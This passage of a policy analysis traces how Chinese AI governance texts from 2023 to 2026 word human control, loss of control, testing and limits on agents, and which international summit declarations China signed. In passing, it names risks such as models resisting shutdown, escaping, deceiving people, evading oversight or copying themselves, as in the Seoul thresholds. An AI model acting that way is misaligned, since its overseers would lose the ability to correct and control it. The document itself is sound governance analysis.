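The 2025 Action Plan has one point devoted to safety, the tenth of thirteen. The official English version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), titles it "Advancing the governance of AI safety".

It starts with timely risk assessment, targeted measures to prevent and respond to risks, and a widely recognised safety framework. The Chinese word for assessment here, 研判, means studying a situation and forming a judgement, as an intelligence analyst would, and does not imply a technical test.

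According to the next sentence, countries should "explore" managing AI by category and tier, and should build a system for testing and evaluating its risks. In 2023, the verb for tiered management was stronger ("carry out") and the verb for testing slightly weaker ("promote the establishment of"). Such tests could help prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control if the testers checked whether a model helps to design pathogens or resists shutdown. The document lists no dangerous capabilities to test for and does not say what should happen to a model that has them.

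The same sentence contains the main addition of 2025, which is threat information and emergency response. Neither the Initiative nor the texts of 2024 had anything like it. The two language versions point in somewhat different directions:

- **Chinese:** 推进威胁信息共享和应急处置机制建设, "advance the building of mechanisms for sharing threat information and handling emergencies".
- **Official English:** countries should share information and develop an emergency response, both concerning "AI safety risks and threats".

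"Threat information" is a term from cybersecurity, where organisations exchange details of attacks and software weaknesses. The English phrase "AI safety risks", which has no counterpart in the Chinese text, makes the measure sound more like governments warning each other about dangerous models. The measure may be intended to cover both. It would help more than anything else in point 10 after an AI system had escaped, because other countries would need to hear about it quickly and have a response ready. The plan does not specify who would report which incidents to whom, which would have to be settled for this to work.

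The drafters next address data security and the protection of personal information, including how data is handled when developers collect training material and when models generate output. They then call for more spending on research, for "secure development standards", and for better "interpretability, transparency, and safety". The Chinese sentence uses the same word for "secure" and "safety". The list no longer includes predictability, which developers were asked to improve in 2023.

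In 2023, China's proposals called on developers to build traceability into the technology, while in 2025 they called on countries to explore a traceability management system for AI services to prevent misuse and abuse. Such a system would help an investigator find the person behind a forged video, and might deter some people from making one. It would do little about a model that misbehaves inside a laboratory before any service exists.

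The Action Plan's Chinese wording on misuse is also milder than that of the earlier documents. The Initiative used 恶用滥用 ("malicious use and abuse"), and the Shanghai Declaration used 误用、滥用或恶用 ("misuse, abuse or malicious use"). The Action Plan uses only 误用、滥用 ("misuse, abuse"), without the word for malicious use, and it doesn't mention terrorists or criminal groups. Point 10 ends with a proposal for open platforms where countries can share good practice.

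Two other measures in the plan concern safety testing. Under point 9, public bodies should regularly assess the safety of the AI they use in services such as health care and transport. Under point 12, leading AI countries should help build platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments, so that one country could rely on another's tests. This might one day spare poorer countries from testing frontier models themselves, although the plan lists it as development aid, alongside joint laboratories and training courses.

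The plan does not mention human control, loss of control or military AI in either language. The Chinese word for "frontier", 前沿, occurs once, in point 1, where it describes innovations that everyone should explore together.

The plan lists 安全可控 among its guiding principles. The official English translation is "ensuring safety and controllability". An unofficial translation in the newsletter Sinocism is "ensuring security and control", which an English reader could easily take as a demand that people stay in charge. The Chinese term is the stock adjective used in the plans of 2017 and 2019.

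### Human control returns at the Security Council

Two months later, on 24 September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu addressed the Security Council on AI and international peace. According to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI lethal autonomous weapons*, which relies on the Turkish agency Anadolu, Ma called it essential "to ensure that AI remains under human control" and to prevent lethal autonomous weapons. If the quotation is accurate, China was still calling for human control of AI. But because Ma was discussing weapons, he probably meant command over weapons rather than humanity's ability to correct a very capable AI.

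The summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), doesn't contain the phrase "human control". It says countries must adhere to "the bottom line of peaceful utilization and security and controllability". The summary may be condensed, and the two phrases may come from different sentences of the speech. The ministry's staff may also have treated "controllability" as a fair summary of "human control".

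### Why is the clause missing in 2025?

The table compares the five written texts. It leaves out Ma's speech because a summary cannot show what a speaker omitted.

| Text | Human control | Malicious use | Military AI | Testing and assessment | Emergency response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Initiative | Duty of developers | Terrorists, extremists, organised crime | "Prudent and responsible" attitude | By risk level | None |
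| UN resolution, July 2024 | None | In general terms | Outside its scope | Only as stages in a system's life cycle | None |
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | Only over AI that guards against AI risks | Terrorists, extremists, organised crime | None | By risk level | None |
| Capacity-building plan, September 2024 | None; "controllability" in a heading | None | None | Joint risk assessment | None |
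| 2025 Action Plan | None; "controllability" as a principle | "Misuse and abuse", no group named | None | Risk testing system | Yes |

The table shows that the clause was already missing from the Shanghai Declaration, a year before the Action Plan, so the events of 2025 cannot explain why it was first dropped. This rules out, for example, the explanation that competition with Washington pushed safety language aside as China replied to the White House's own AI action plan. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) points out that the White House plan came out a few days before China's.

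A wider audience is not a convincing reason either, because the 2023 Initiative had already gone to every UN member state. The type of meeting may matter more. Zhang in 2023 and Ma in 2025 both spoke of human control at the Security Council, which deals with peace and security. The day after his speech there, Ma addressed the launch of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, begins its summary with sovereign equality and every country's right to develop AI. But two speeches by one official are limited evidence, and the Initiative is a counterexample, since Xi presented it at the Belt and Road Forum, which is about development.

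The Action Plan focuses on development. ANSI's summary of its priorities lists infrastructure, applications, data, openness, sustainability and help for poorer countries, and mentions security only in connection with data. This focus explains why the plan has a single point on safety, but not why the drafters kept tiered management, testing and traceability from the fifth proposal in that point, added emergency response, and left out a sixteen-character clause.

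That leaves the possibility that the drafters thought "controllability" covered it. There is some evidence for this. The ministry's summary has "controllability" where the news report has "human control". In a December 2024 report on AI risk, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, singled out the passage on safety, reliability, controllability and fairness as the 2023 Initiative's emphasis. The report's preface doesn't mention the Initiative's human-control clause. Chinese institutions evidently use this stock list to stand for everything the Initiative says about risk.

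The 2023 Initiative uses both "controllable", in the preamble, and "human control", in the fifth proposal, so it does not treat one as a substitute for the other. If the two were fully interchangeable, there would also have been little reason to put "human control" back into the 2026 Chair's Statement.

A variant of this explanation is that the drafters saw no need to repeat what Xi had already proposed. China clearly still stood by the Initiative, which it put first in its November 2025 submission to the UN commission, with the clause intact. But the Action Plan repeats other parts of the Initiative without mentioning it.

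The controllability explanation therefore has the best evidence, but all of it is circumstantial, and none of it comes from the people who wrote the plan. It would also explain only the wording, not the change in who is responsible. The 2023 Initiative gives AI developers the task of keeping AI under human control, whereas the 2025 Action Plan lists "controllability" among the principles for "all parties" and makes no one in particular responsible for ensuring it.

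## What did the Shanghai and Shenzhen meetings of 2026 add?

On 17 July 2026, Xinhua published the Chinese texts of Xi's speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai and the 2026 Chair's Statement. Both bring back the demand that AI always remain under human control, and both go further on risk than the 2025 Action Plan. Xi spoke of measures against loss of control, and the Chair's Statement has separate points on frontier models, AI agents and international crisis management. Little of this appears in the leaders' text from the APEC summit in Shenzhen that November, where China needed the agreement of the United States and other governments.

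### Xi's four questions and four proposals

Xi's *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026) begins with four questions. The first, in the English version, is how to "get along with thinking machines". The others are how to stay safe when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up when technology challenges ethics, and how everyone can benefit when the gap between countries is widening.

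Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, connects the first question, which sounds ominous in English, with a long-standing official hope that people will work alongside machine intelligence, provided that humans keep firm control. Xi went on to call AI a "trusted tool for humanity", a much less threatening description than a machine that thinks.

Xi's four proposals concern openness and innovation, risk, respect between civilisations, and global governance. The second asks countries to take seriously AI's 内生和衍生风险, "inherent and secondary risks". Inherent risks (内生, "arising from within") come from the technology itself, while secondary risks follow from its use. China's domestic AI Safety Governance Framework uses the same terms. Arcesati reads the distinction as a sign that Xi may be worried about safety flaws in the design of models. If that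 is right, the distinction is more informative than the human-control clause, which has appeared in Chinese documents since 2021 with several meanings.

Xi then called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, for preventing misuse, and finally for human control. The 2023 Initiative made developers responsible for ensuring human control, but here Xi did not say who should ensure it. He ended this part of the speech, which was about risk, by turning to the dispute over technology, asking everyone to oppose stretching the concept of national security and placing one country's security above that of others. Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) sets this complaint beside Washington's restrictions on exports of advanced chips.

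The most important sentence on loss of control comes near the end. The official English asks countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Xi's Chinese wording is more demanding. It uses the construction 越是……越要 ("the more … the more") to say that the faster AI technology advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against loss of control (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). If AI development accelerated, improving safeguards at a steady pace would satisfy only the English version.

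When Xi spoke of loss of control, he probably meant AI systems that misbehave, and Arcesati thinks so too. The grammatical subject of his sentence is the development of AI technology, so he could have meant an industry that grows faster than regulators can control it, which was one possible meaning of the "runaway wild horse" that Zhang Jun described to the Security Council in 2023. But Xi had already asked for precise oversight in the preceding clause, and he would hardly have listed the same thing twice. According to Arcesati, Xi had raised loss of control in January at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general, and the Shanghai speech is his first known use of the term specifically for AI.

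She adds that the day before the speech, the party's main theoretical journal published an essay with a broader idea of human control, which included preserving human judgement and power. On that view, a society could lose control by leaving its decisions to machines, even if the machines followed instructions. Education and limits on automation would help prevent this, but off switches and tests of dangerous capabilities would do little.

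Xi also compared AI to a 千里马 (a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day) and said China would make sure it ran both fast and steadily. The speech's concrete pledges were all about expanding the use of AI. Over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places, build AI application centres with six regional groupings, and bring its weather-warning system MAZU to 30 countries. Xi attached no money, institution or deadline to the measures against loss of control.

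### Points 7 to 10 of the Chair's Statement

Point 7 of the Chair's Statement largely repeats Xi's second proposal. The Chinese text lists the same legal, monitoring, warning and emergency systems in the same order and ends with the same human-control clause. The drafters added a focus on risk, "agile governance" and the tiered management already in the 2025 Action Plan. Because the passages match so closely, they are better evidence of one decision to restore the clause than of two independent endorsements. The host also published what "the Conference noted" before most of the sessions had taken place, as the conference lasted until 20 July.

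Point 8 has no counterpart in Xi's speech. It begins with the effects of frontier AI on 网络安全, "cybersecurity", and potential threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. The English version on the Chinese news site Jiemian replaces "cybersecurity" with "the security of and in the use of ICTs" (information and communications technologies), the cumbersome phrase that UN diplomats use. Then come four requests to the world's leading AI companies:

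- to be prudent in research and development;
- to fit large models with "necessary guardrails";
- to deploy frontier models safely;
- to guard against systemic risks.

The 2025 Action Plan used "frontier" to describe innovations for everyone to explore, but here it describes models that could do harm, and their developers must prevent that harm. The requests are loosely worded. The Chinese verb for fitting guardrails, 加装, usually refers to adding equipment to something that already exists, so it would fit filters on a finished model better than changes to how a company trains it. "Systemic risk" is undefined, and after a list of banks and power grids it could just mean a failure that spreads from one network to the next. Only the request for prudence in research clearly applies before a dangerous model exists.

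Under point 9, agents should have clearly defined decision-making authority and limits on their behaviour, with mechanisms for tracing what they do and warning of risks. Developers should also improve agents' 内生安全能力, their built-in safety. Point 9 is the closest the statement comes to a practical measure against loss of control, since an agent that lacks permission to spend money or change its own code has fewer ways to cause trouble. The limits work only if the agent respects them or cannot get round them. The statement does not call for a way to stop an agent.

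The official English translation makes point 9 sound stricter than it is. In the English, agents "must" operate within these limits, but the Chinese word is 应当, which the translators render as "should" in most of the other points. On the same day, the CAC published its own cooperation initiative on agents. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, points out that one section is about respecting "diverse governance models", so a shared concern about agents need not lead to shared rules.

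Point 10 again mentions terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, who appeared in the 2023 Initiative but not in the 2025 Action Plan. It ends by calling for "necessary crisis management and emergency response mechanisms", to be set up internationally. That sentence is about misuse, so the mechanisms may be meant only for attacks by people. But officials facing an attack on a power grid might not know for hours whether a criminal had directed the AI, and they would need to call each other either way. The statement doesn't specify who would make the call, what would trigger it or what the other side would be obliged to do.

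| Subject | 2025 Action Plan | 2026 Chair's Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | None; "controllability" as a principle | Point 7, with nobody named as responsible |
| Duties of frontier developers | None | Point 8 |
| Limits on agents | None in the safety point | Point 9 |
| Terrorists and criminal groups | Not named | Point 10 |
| Emergency response | Yes | Point 7, and internationally in point 10 |
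| Testing for risks | Yes | None |
| Sharing threat information | Yes | None |
| Military AI | None | None |

The Chair's Statement drops testing, even as it adds other things. The only thing it says countries should systematically assess is AI's effect on employment (point 6). It does include technical monitoring, which can show that a deployed system has begun to behave badly. Testing can show this before release, when a company can still withhold the model.

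Chinese institutions were probably still interested in testing. A week earlier, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, had launched an initiative at a UN technology summit in Geneva for organisations worldwide to pool their methods of evaluating foundation models (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). But the omission means that the strongest Chinese conference text on frontier models calls for their safe deployment without calling for anyone to check that they are safe.

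The opening paragraphs also keep the emphasis on development, calling for "prominence" for international cooperation on capacity-building and urgent action on the uneven distribution of resources. They list ethics, data security and regulation as the problems arising from AI's rapid progress. The host's concern about frontier models first appears in point 7.

### Which companies are "leading"?

Point 8 is addressed to 全球领先的人工智能企业, "globally leading AI companies". In July 2026 most such companies were American. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of its first report, the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States had roughly 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted by Hürriyet Daily News, said the United States had a clear lead in advanced chips and in the most expensive kind of model development.

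The wording elsewhere in the statement supports this reading. The drafters wrote 各国企业, "companies of all countries", in point 12 on fair competition, but chose a narrower group in point 8. Chinese scholars also use similar words as a criticism. Wang and Jiang, research assistants at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, write that "a few countries and leading enterprises" continue to concentrate computing power, data and models while developing countries go without. A Chinese official who had read such papers might well think of a Californian company when reading point 8.

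The timing also fits this reading. DigiChina's editors mention tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models in the run-up to the conference, and point 8 starts with cybersecurity. This evidence is all indirect, since no drafter has explained the phrase.

The first argument for a general reading is the progress of China's own companies. Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference, and Samm Sacks of New America says it caused a "firestorm" among American policymakers. China's government displays such models to visiting heads of state, so it can hardly deny that its companies are among the leaders. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group links Beijing's greater attention to safety with this progress. She writes that while Chinese models lagged, officials treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern and thought it enough to regulate applications.

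Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects the speech to have consequences in China, most likely more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese providers may publish. If she is right, point 8 describes what Beijing was preparing to ask of its own companies. Chinese texts aimed at Washington also usually contain a hint, such as Xi's remark about one country's security, but point 8 has none.

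The general reading fits the text better, while the American reading explains whom the text affected most at the time. The two are compatible, because a standard for whoever is at the frontier burdens a country little while its rivals are ahead and more as its own companies catch up. The standard also has a loophole, since a developer slightly behind the best models could say that point 8 is meant for others, even if its model were good enough to help attack a power station. The test of Beijing's intentions will be what its regulators demand of companies such as Moonshot. According to Lu, they still imposed only modest requirements on foundation models in July 2026.

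### Ethics, WAICO and the dialogue in Geneva

The other documents of that month add much less. An action plan on international AI ethics governance came out in Shanghai on 17 July, under the guidance of the industry ministry and other bodies. According to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), its priorities include ethical oversight throughout an AI system's life cycle and regulation according to risk. It also calls for clarifying who is responsible for what in development and deployment, which would fill a gap in point 7 if carried out. It supports research on explainability, privacy and bias, and protections for women, children, older people and people with disabilities. The plan addresses ordinary social harms, and CADE's summary mentions neither catastrophic misuse nor loss of control.

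The agreement founding WAICO is a treaty, but the published accounts of it describe no safety obligations. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) mentions safety only as part of the general direction AI should take. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body of mainly post-Soviet states, puts promoting safe and ethical AI after widening access to AI technology.

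The final paragraph of the Chair's Statement describes WAICO's purposes as narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries and helping the Global South build its capacity for innovation, application and governance. It does not list safety among them. WAICO's principles include respect for sovereignty. Building governance capacity could include safety work, since a country that learns to govern AI might also learn to test it. But the statement gives WAICO no evident authority over frontier developers, and the developers with the most computing power are in a country that was not among WAICO's founders.

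Membership has nonetheless grown from 29 founding signatories to at least 34. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

China's priorities look less unusual beside those of other governments. The UN invited all 193 member states to its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Contributors sent more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group of contributors to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In Geneva, American officials stressed adoption and growth, and the European Union warned against a race to the bottom. Tanner and colleagues do not report what China's delegation said, so the best evidence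 of China's position that month is the Chair's Statement. Point 11 of the statement supports the Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel as ways to build consensus and share good practice.

The panel's report gave the delegates in Geneva a reason for urgency that resembles Xi's closing line. The scientists found that the length of software tasks agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. The co-chairs of the Dialogue chose milder themes in their summary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the divide between countries, capacity, human rights and the protection of children among the recurring subjects.

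### What 21 economies accepted in Shenzhen

APEC decides by consensus, so the Shenzhen meeting showed how much of the Shanghai language other members would accept. An earlier APEC forum on AI, which China hosted in Chengdu on 24 July, had gone fairly well. APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) opens with cooperation and innovation, but its Chinese text also encourages members to consider policies that address risk, and to support open-source models developed and deployed with strong safeguards.

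On 16 November, Egypt's El Balad reported that China had proposed a leaders' statement on the digital economy, AI and human well-being, which would also address the risks of developing the technology unsafely. Three days later, the leaders adopted a statement that Xinhua titles *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026). The title includes neither AI nor safety. This may be China's proposal after negotiation, but the reports don't establish that.

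The main text, the Shenzhen Outlook, goes no further. Near the beginning, it commits the leaders to "harnessing the benefits of emerging technologies for trade" (APEC, 2026). ABC Color had expected China to push for AI regulation, but its article *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) reports only praise for APEC's efforts to advance discussions, including its own AI initiative.

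The Outlook has one sentence on malicious use, and press reports made it sound more specific than it is. TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime* mentions AI in its headline, but the words it quotes from the document are "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies", and the accompanying examples are data breaches and online scams. The Outlook only encourages governments to address such risks, and its wording is broad enough to cover both text-message fraud and a terrorist's use of a frontier model.

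Taiwan's delegation said the evening before the adoption that governments still disagreed about concepts and terms, including "AI" and "SI", according to 聯合新聞網's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026). SI presumably stands for "super intelligence", the term Washington had used for its planned talks with Beijing. The delegation warned against reducing the disagreement to a quarrel between the United States and China, and said that APEC negotiations could run to the last minute in any year. Its account therefore does not establish that the Americans struck out China's safety language.

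## Which international declarations on frontier AI risk has China signed?

China endorsed the declarations of the AI summits at Bletchley Park (November 2023), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026), but neither of the two government texts from the Seoul summit (May 2024). Governments can attend and speak at these summits, which Britain started in 2023, without signing the final declaration. Catastrophic harm and loss of control are prominent in the Bletchley declaration and in the statement that ministers signed in Seoul, but absent from the Paris and New Delhi texts. The Bletchley declaration is therefore the only strong summit declaration on frontier risk that China has endorsed.

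### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The UK Government's official text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists 28 countries and the European Union. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, represented China at the summit, two weeks after Xi announced the 2023 Initiative.

The declaration focuses particularly on frontier models. The governments warned that intentional misuse of these models, or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", could cause "serious, even catastrophic" harm. They were especially worried about the risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

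China's own proposals of 2023 to 2025 are less specific than the Bletchley text. The 2023 Initiative asks developers to ensure human control without explaining how they might lose it. The Bletchley text partly explains this, saying that nobody fully understands what frontier models can do, so their capabilities are hard to predict, and that a model may not do what people intend. It also says that developers of "unusually powerful" systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing and evaluating them. Almost three years later, the 2026 Chair's Statement asked leading companies for guardrails but not for testing.

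Governments committed to much less. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to make "respective risk-based policies", accepting that these would differ with national circumstances and laws. China already had its own rules for generative AI and could agree to this without changing anything.

A government may also accept a host's wording because it wants to take part in the talks, so an endorsement is weaker evidence of China's priorities than a text China wrote itself. Still, the endorsement shows that in 2023 China was willing to accept references to "catastrophic" harm and "issues of control" in a document that carried its name.

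### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain chaired the next summit together. It produced two government texts and one pledge by companies.

On 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed on the Seoul Declaration. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2024) lists the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU. China was not part of this session, so saying that it refused to sign would be misleading.

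The stronger text came a day later. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), whose main novelty was a plan for thresholds. A threshold here is the point at which a frontier model would pose a severe risk unless its developer took precautions. The ministers gave two examples of what could put a model over it:

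- **Weapons.** The model can meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons.
- **Evading human oversight.** The model gets round its safeguards, manipulates or deceives people, or copies and adapts itself without human permission.

In the second example, the ministers wrote "capability or propensity", which covers models that tend to escape oversight as well as those that could. They planned to develop proposals for thresholds before the next summit, in Paris. They also recognised that governments have an increasing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models that could pose severe risks.

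China attended the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement. The UK Government's closing press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, says that China "participated in-person", with representatives from government, universities, civil society and top companies, and joined the ministers' discussions on safety. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list of signatories. A country may be missing because it objected, because its delegation was small, or because its government did not reply in time.

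Sixteen AI companies separately signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit, and the UK Government emphasized that they came from China as well as the United States, Europe and the Middle East. The Chinese signatory was the Beijing model developer Zhipu AI. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. The companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models and to set thresholds at which they would consider those risks unmanageable. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, described these as thresholds "beyond which they won’t release their models".

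Zhipu therefore promised to do for its own models roughly what its government had not agreed to do with other governments. The pledge is voluntary and doesn't commit the Chinese state. A Chinese company probably would not have signed such a pledge abroad if regulators at home had firmly opposed it, but that is a guess about how Beijing works.

The ministers in Seoul also resolved to support further editions of an independent scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, now called the International AI Safety Report. China had not signed the ministers' statement, but it was one of 30 countries with a nominee on the advisory panel for the first full edition, published in January 2025. The scientists who wrote the report had the final say over its content, so having a nominee on the panel does not commit Beijing to the findings, though it does keep Chinese experts informed about the evidence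 on which any threshold would have to be based.

### Paris, February 2025

China sent a more senior representative to Paris, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing. RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that he offered to cooperate with other governments on security and to share achievements in AI. China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) omits the thresholds that ministers had promised for the summit and contains nothing on catastrophic harm or loss of control. The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", such as disinformation. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI.

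The AI Action Summit (2025) statement contained much for China to like. The signatories stressed help for developing countries, reaffirmed their support for a dialogue and a scientific panel under the UN, and listed the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai among the coming "milestones". The copy on the Canadian prime minister's website lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. The French presidency's copy adds research institutes, campaign groups and the company Hugging Face, so reported totals vary depending on which copy is used and how signatories are counted.

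A country may decline to sign a declaration even if it is concerned about severe AI risk. Britain founded the summit series out of such concern but did not sign the Paris statement. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that Britain refused because it found too little practical content on global governance in the statement.

### New Delhi, February 2026

Chen Jiachang, another vice minister of science and technology, spoke for China in New Delhi. He presented the 2023 Initiative and promoted the UN resolution on capacity-building, according to an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University (I-AIIG, 2026). In the institute's account, he also mentioned "risks and challenges" that countries must face together but did not name any.

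China helped a little with the preparation. Liang Zheng, the institute's vice dean, sat on the working group on "Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency" and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents. That group's part of the declaration is mostly about energy use. A colleague who came with the Chinese delegation attended a side event on the science of frontier AI safety. So Chinese experts were discussing frontier risk in New Delhi, but separately from the declaration their government endorsed.

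Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that both China and the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The declaration is not legally binding, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI Summit in India concludes with 86 countries signing New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and it is mainly about access to computing power, skills and connectivity. By 24 February, 91 countries and organisations had joined it, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

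The English text of the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration on an Indian embassy's website does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". One sentence seems to be a weaker version of one in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. Governments wrote at Bletchley that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent", and in New Delhi that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They then expressed support for technical solutions, suitable policy frameworks and "industry-led voluntary measures".

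One of the declaration's seven pillars is about secure and trustworthy AI, but it does not distinguish a model that can help build a weapon from a chatbot with a software bug. The Hindustan Times is therefore generous in citing the pillar as evidence that the summit did not abandon the older concerns. The change from "safety" to "security" would not show in Chinese anyway, because *anquan* (安全) means both.

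### The meetings on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a second series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). These summits concern weapons and military decisions, so "control" mostly means command over weapons. China stopped supporting them after the first summit.

China endorsed the first of three REAIM summit declarations but not the next two, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. More than 50 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the "Call to Action" in The Hague in 2023. More than 60, including the United States but not China, endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. In February 2026, 85 states attended the summit in A Coruña, Spain, but only 40 had endorsed its "Pathways to Action" when RSIS published its commentary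 later that month, and neither China nor the United States was among them. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since listed 45 endorsements on its page *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), still without either country.

Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that delegates in A Coruña discussed strained relations between the United States and its European allies, which made some countries hesitate to sign. These tensions may explain why some European or American names are missing, but they hardly explain why China's is.

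The text is undemanding, covering international law, testing over a military system's whole life and human responsibility for its use. The expert commission that advised the summits had also recommended a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the drafters left this out. RSIS attributes the omission to the nuclear powers' dislike of any conditions on their arsenals. In 2025 every nuclear-armed state, including China, voted against or abstained on a UN resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Yet China had agreed with the United States a year earlier that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it could evidently accept the principle without wanting to support a particular text about it.

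### The signatures side by side

| Text | Frontier-risk language | China's decision | US decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Strong: catastrophic harm, misuse, issues of control | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | General: safety alongside innovation and inclusivity | Not in the session | Endorsed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Strongest: thresholds, weapons, evading oversight | Attended, did not sign | Signed |
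| Paris statement, February 2025 | Weak: "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Very weak: "security aspects" | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Not its subject (military use) | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Not its subject (military use) | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Not its subject (military use) | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

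China and the United States have each signed texts from three of the four civilian summits. China did not sign in Seoul, where the language on severe risk was strongest, and the United States did not sign in Paris, where there was almost none. China's signatures in Paris and New Delhi are weak evidence of concern about frontier AI, since a government with no interest in the subject could have signed both texts. They are not evidence of indifference either, since most of the governments that had accepted the plan for thresholds in Seoul also signed these weaker texts.

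### Why not Seoul?

The ministers' statement of May 2024 is the only declaration with strong text on frontier risk that China did not sign despite being present. Four explanations are worth testing, though all of them rely partly on inference.

If China objected to the Seoul statement, it was more likely to being held to thresholds than to the subject of frontier risk. At Bletchley, governments acknowledged a danger. In Seoul, they set out to define the point at which it becomes severe, and other countries could later use that definition against a Chinese company. China signed before the thresholds appeared and again after they were dropped. It is very unlikely that China objected to the risks themselves, since only four months after Seoul, TC260 raised the possibility of a self-copying AI in Framework 1.0, which is close to what the ministers had meant by evading oversight. In Paris, China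 also signed a passage that calls the Bletchley and Seoul summits "essential" for cooperation on AI safety and "notes" the voluntary commitments made there. In diplomatic usage, to note something is to acknowledge it without approving it, so China conceded little, but a government hostile to the whole Seoul approach would probably have tried to get the sentence removed. This explanation is inferred from the wording and timing of the texts, and no statement by a Chinese official supports it.

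China's absence from the leaders' meeting may have put it off signing the ministers' statement, though this is only a plausible inference. The official list confirms that the leaders met without China. In the version that the UK Government published, they also called for cooperation "to protect and promote democratic values", which Beijing would have had trouble endorsing. The ministers' statement has no such phrase, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed it. But the ministers presented their work as building on the priorities of the first day, so China would have been signing up to an agenda that a smaller group had discussed without it. The ministers also gave a "unique role" to AI safety institutes. Several signatories had one, while China had none with that name, but the text allows for "other relevant institutions", so this alone need not have stopped any country from signing.

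**A preference for the UN** has the most official support as a principle. The 2023 Initiative contains it, and Chen Jiachang returned to the UN resolution on capacity-building in his New Delhi speech. But it explains little about the signatures. China endorsed the texts of Bletchley, The Hague, Paris and New Delhi, which were all outside the UN, and it did not vote for the UN's 2025 resolution on AI and nuclear weapons. The preference might have been the deciding factor against a text that China already disliked, but it cannot have been a rule.

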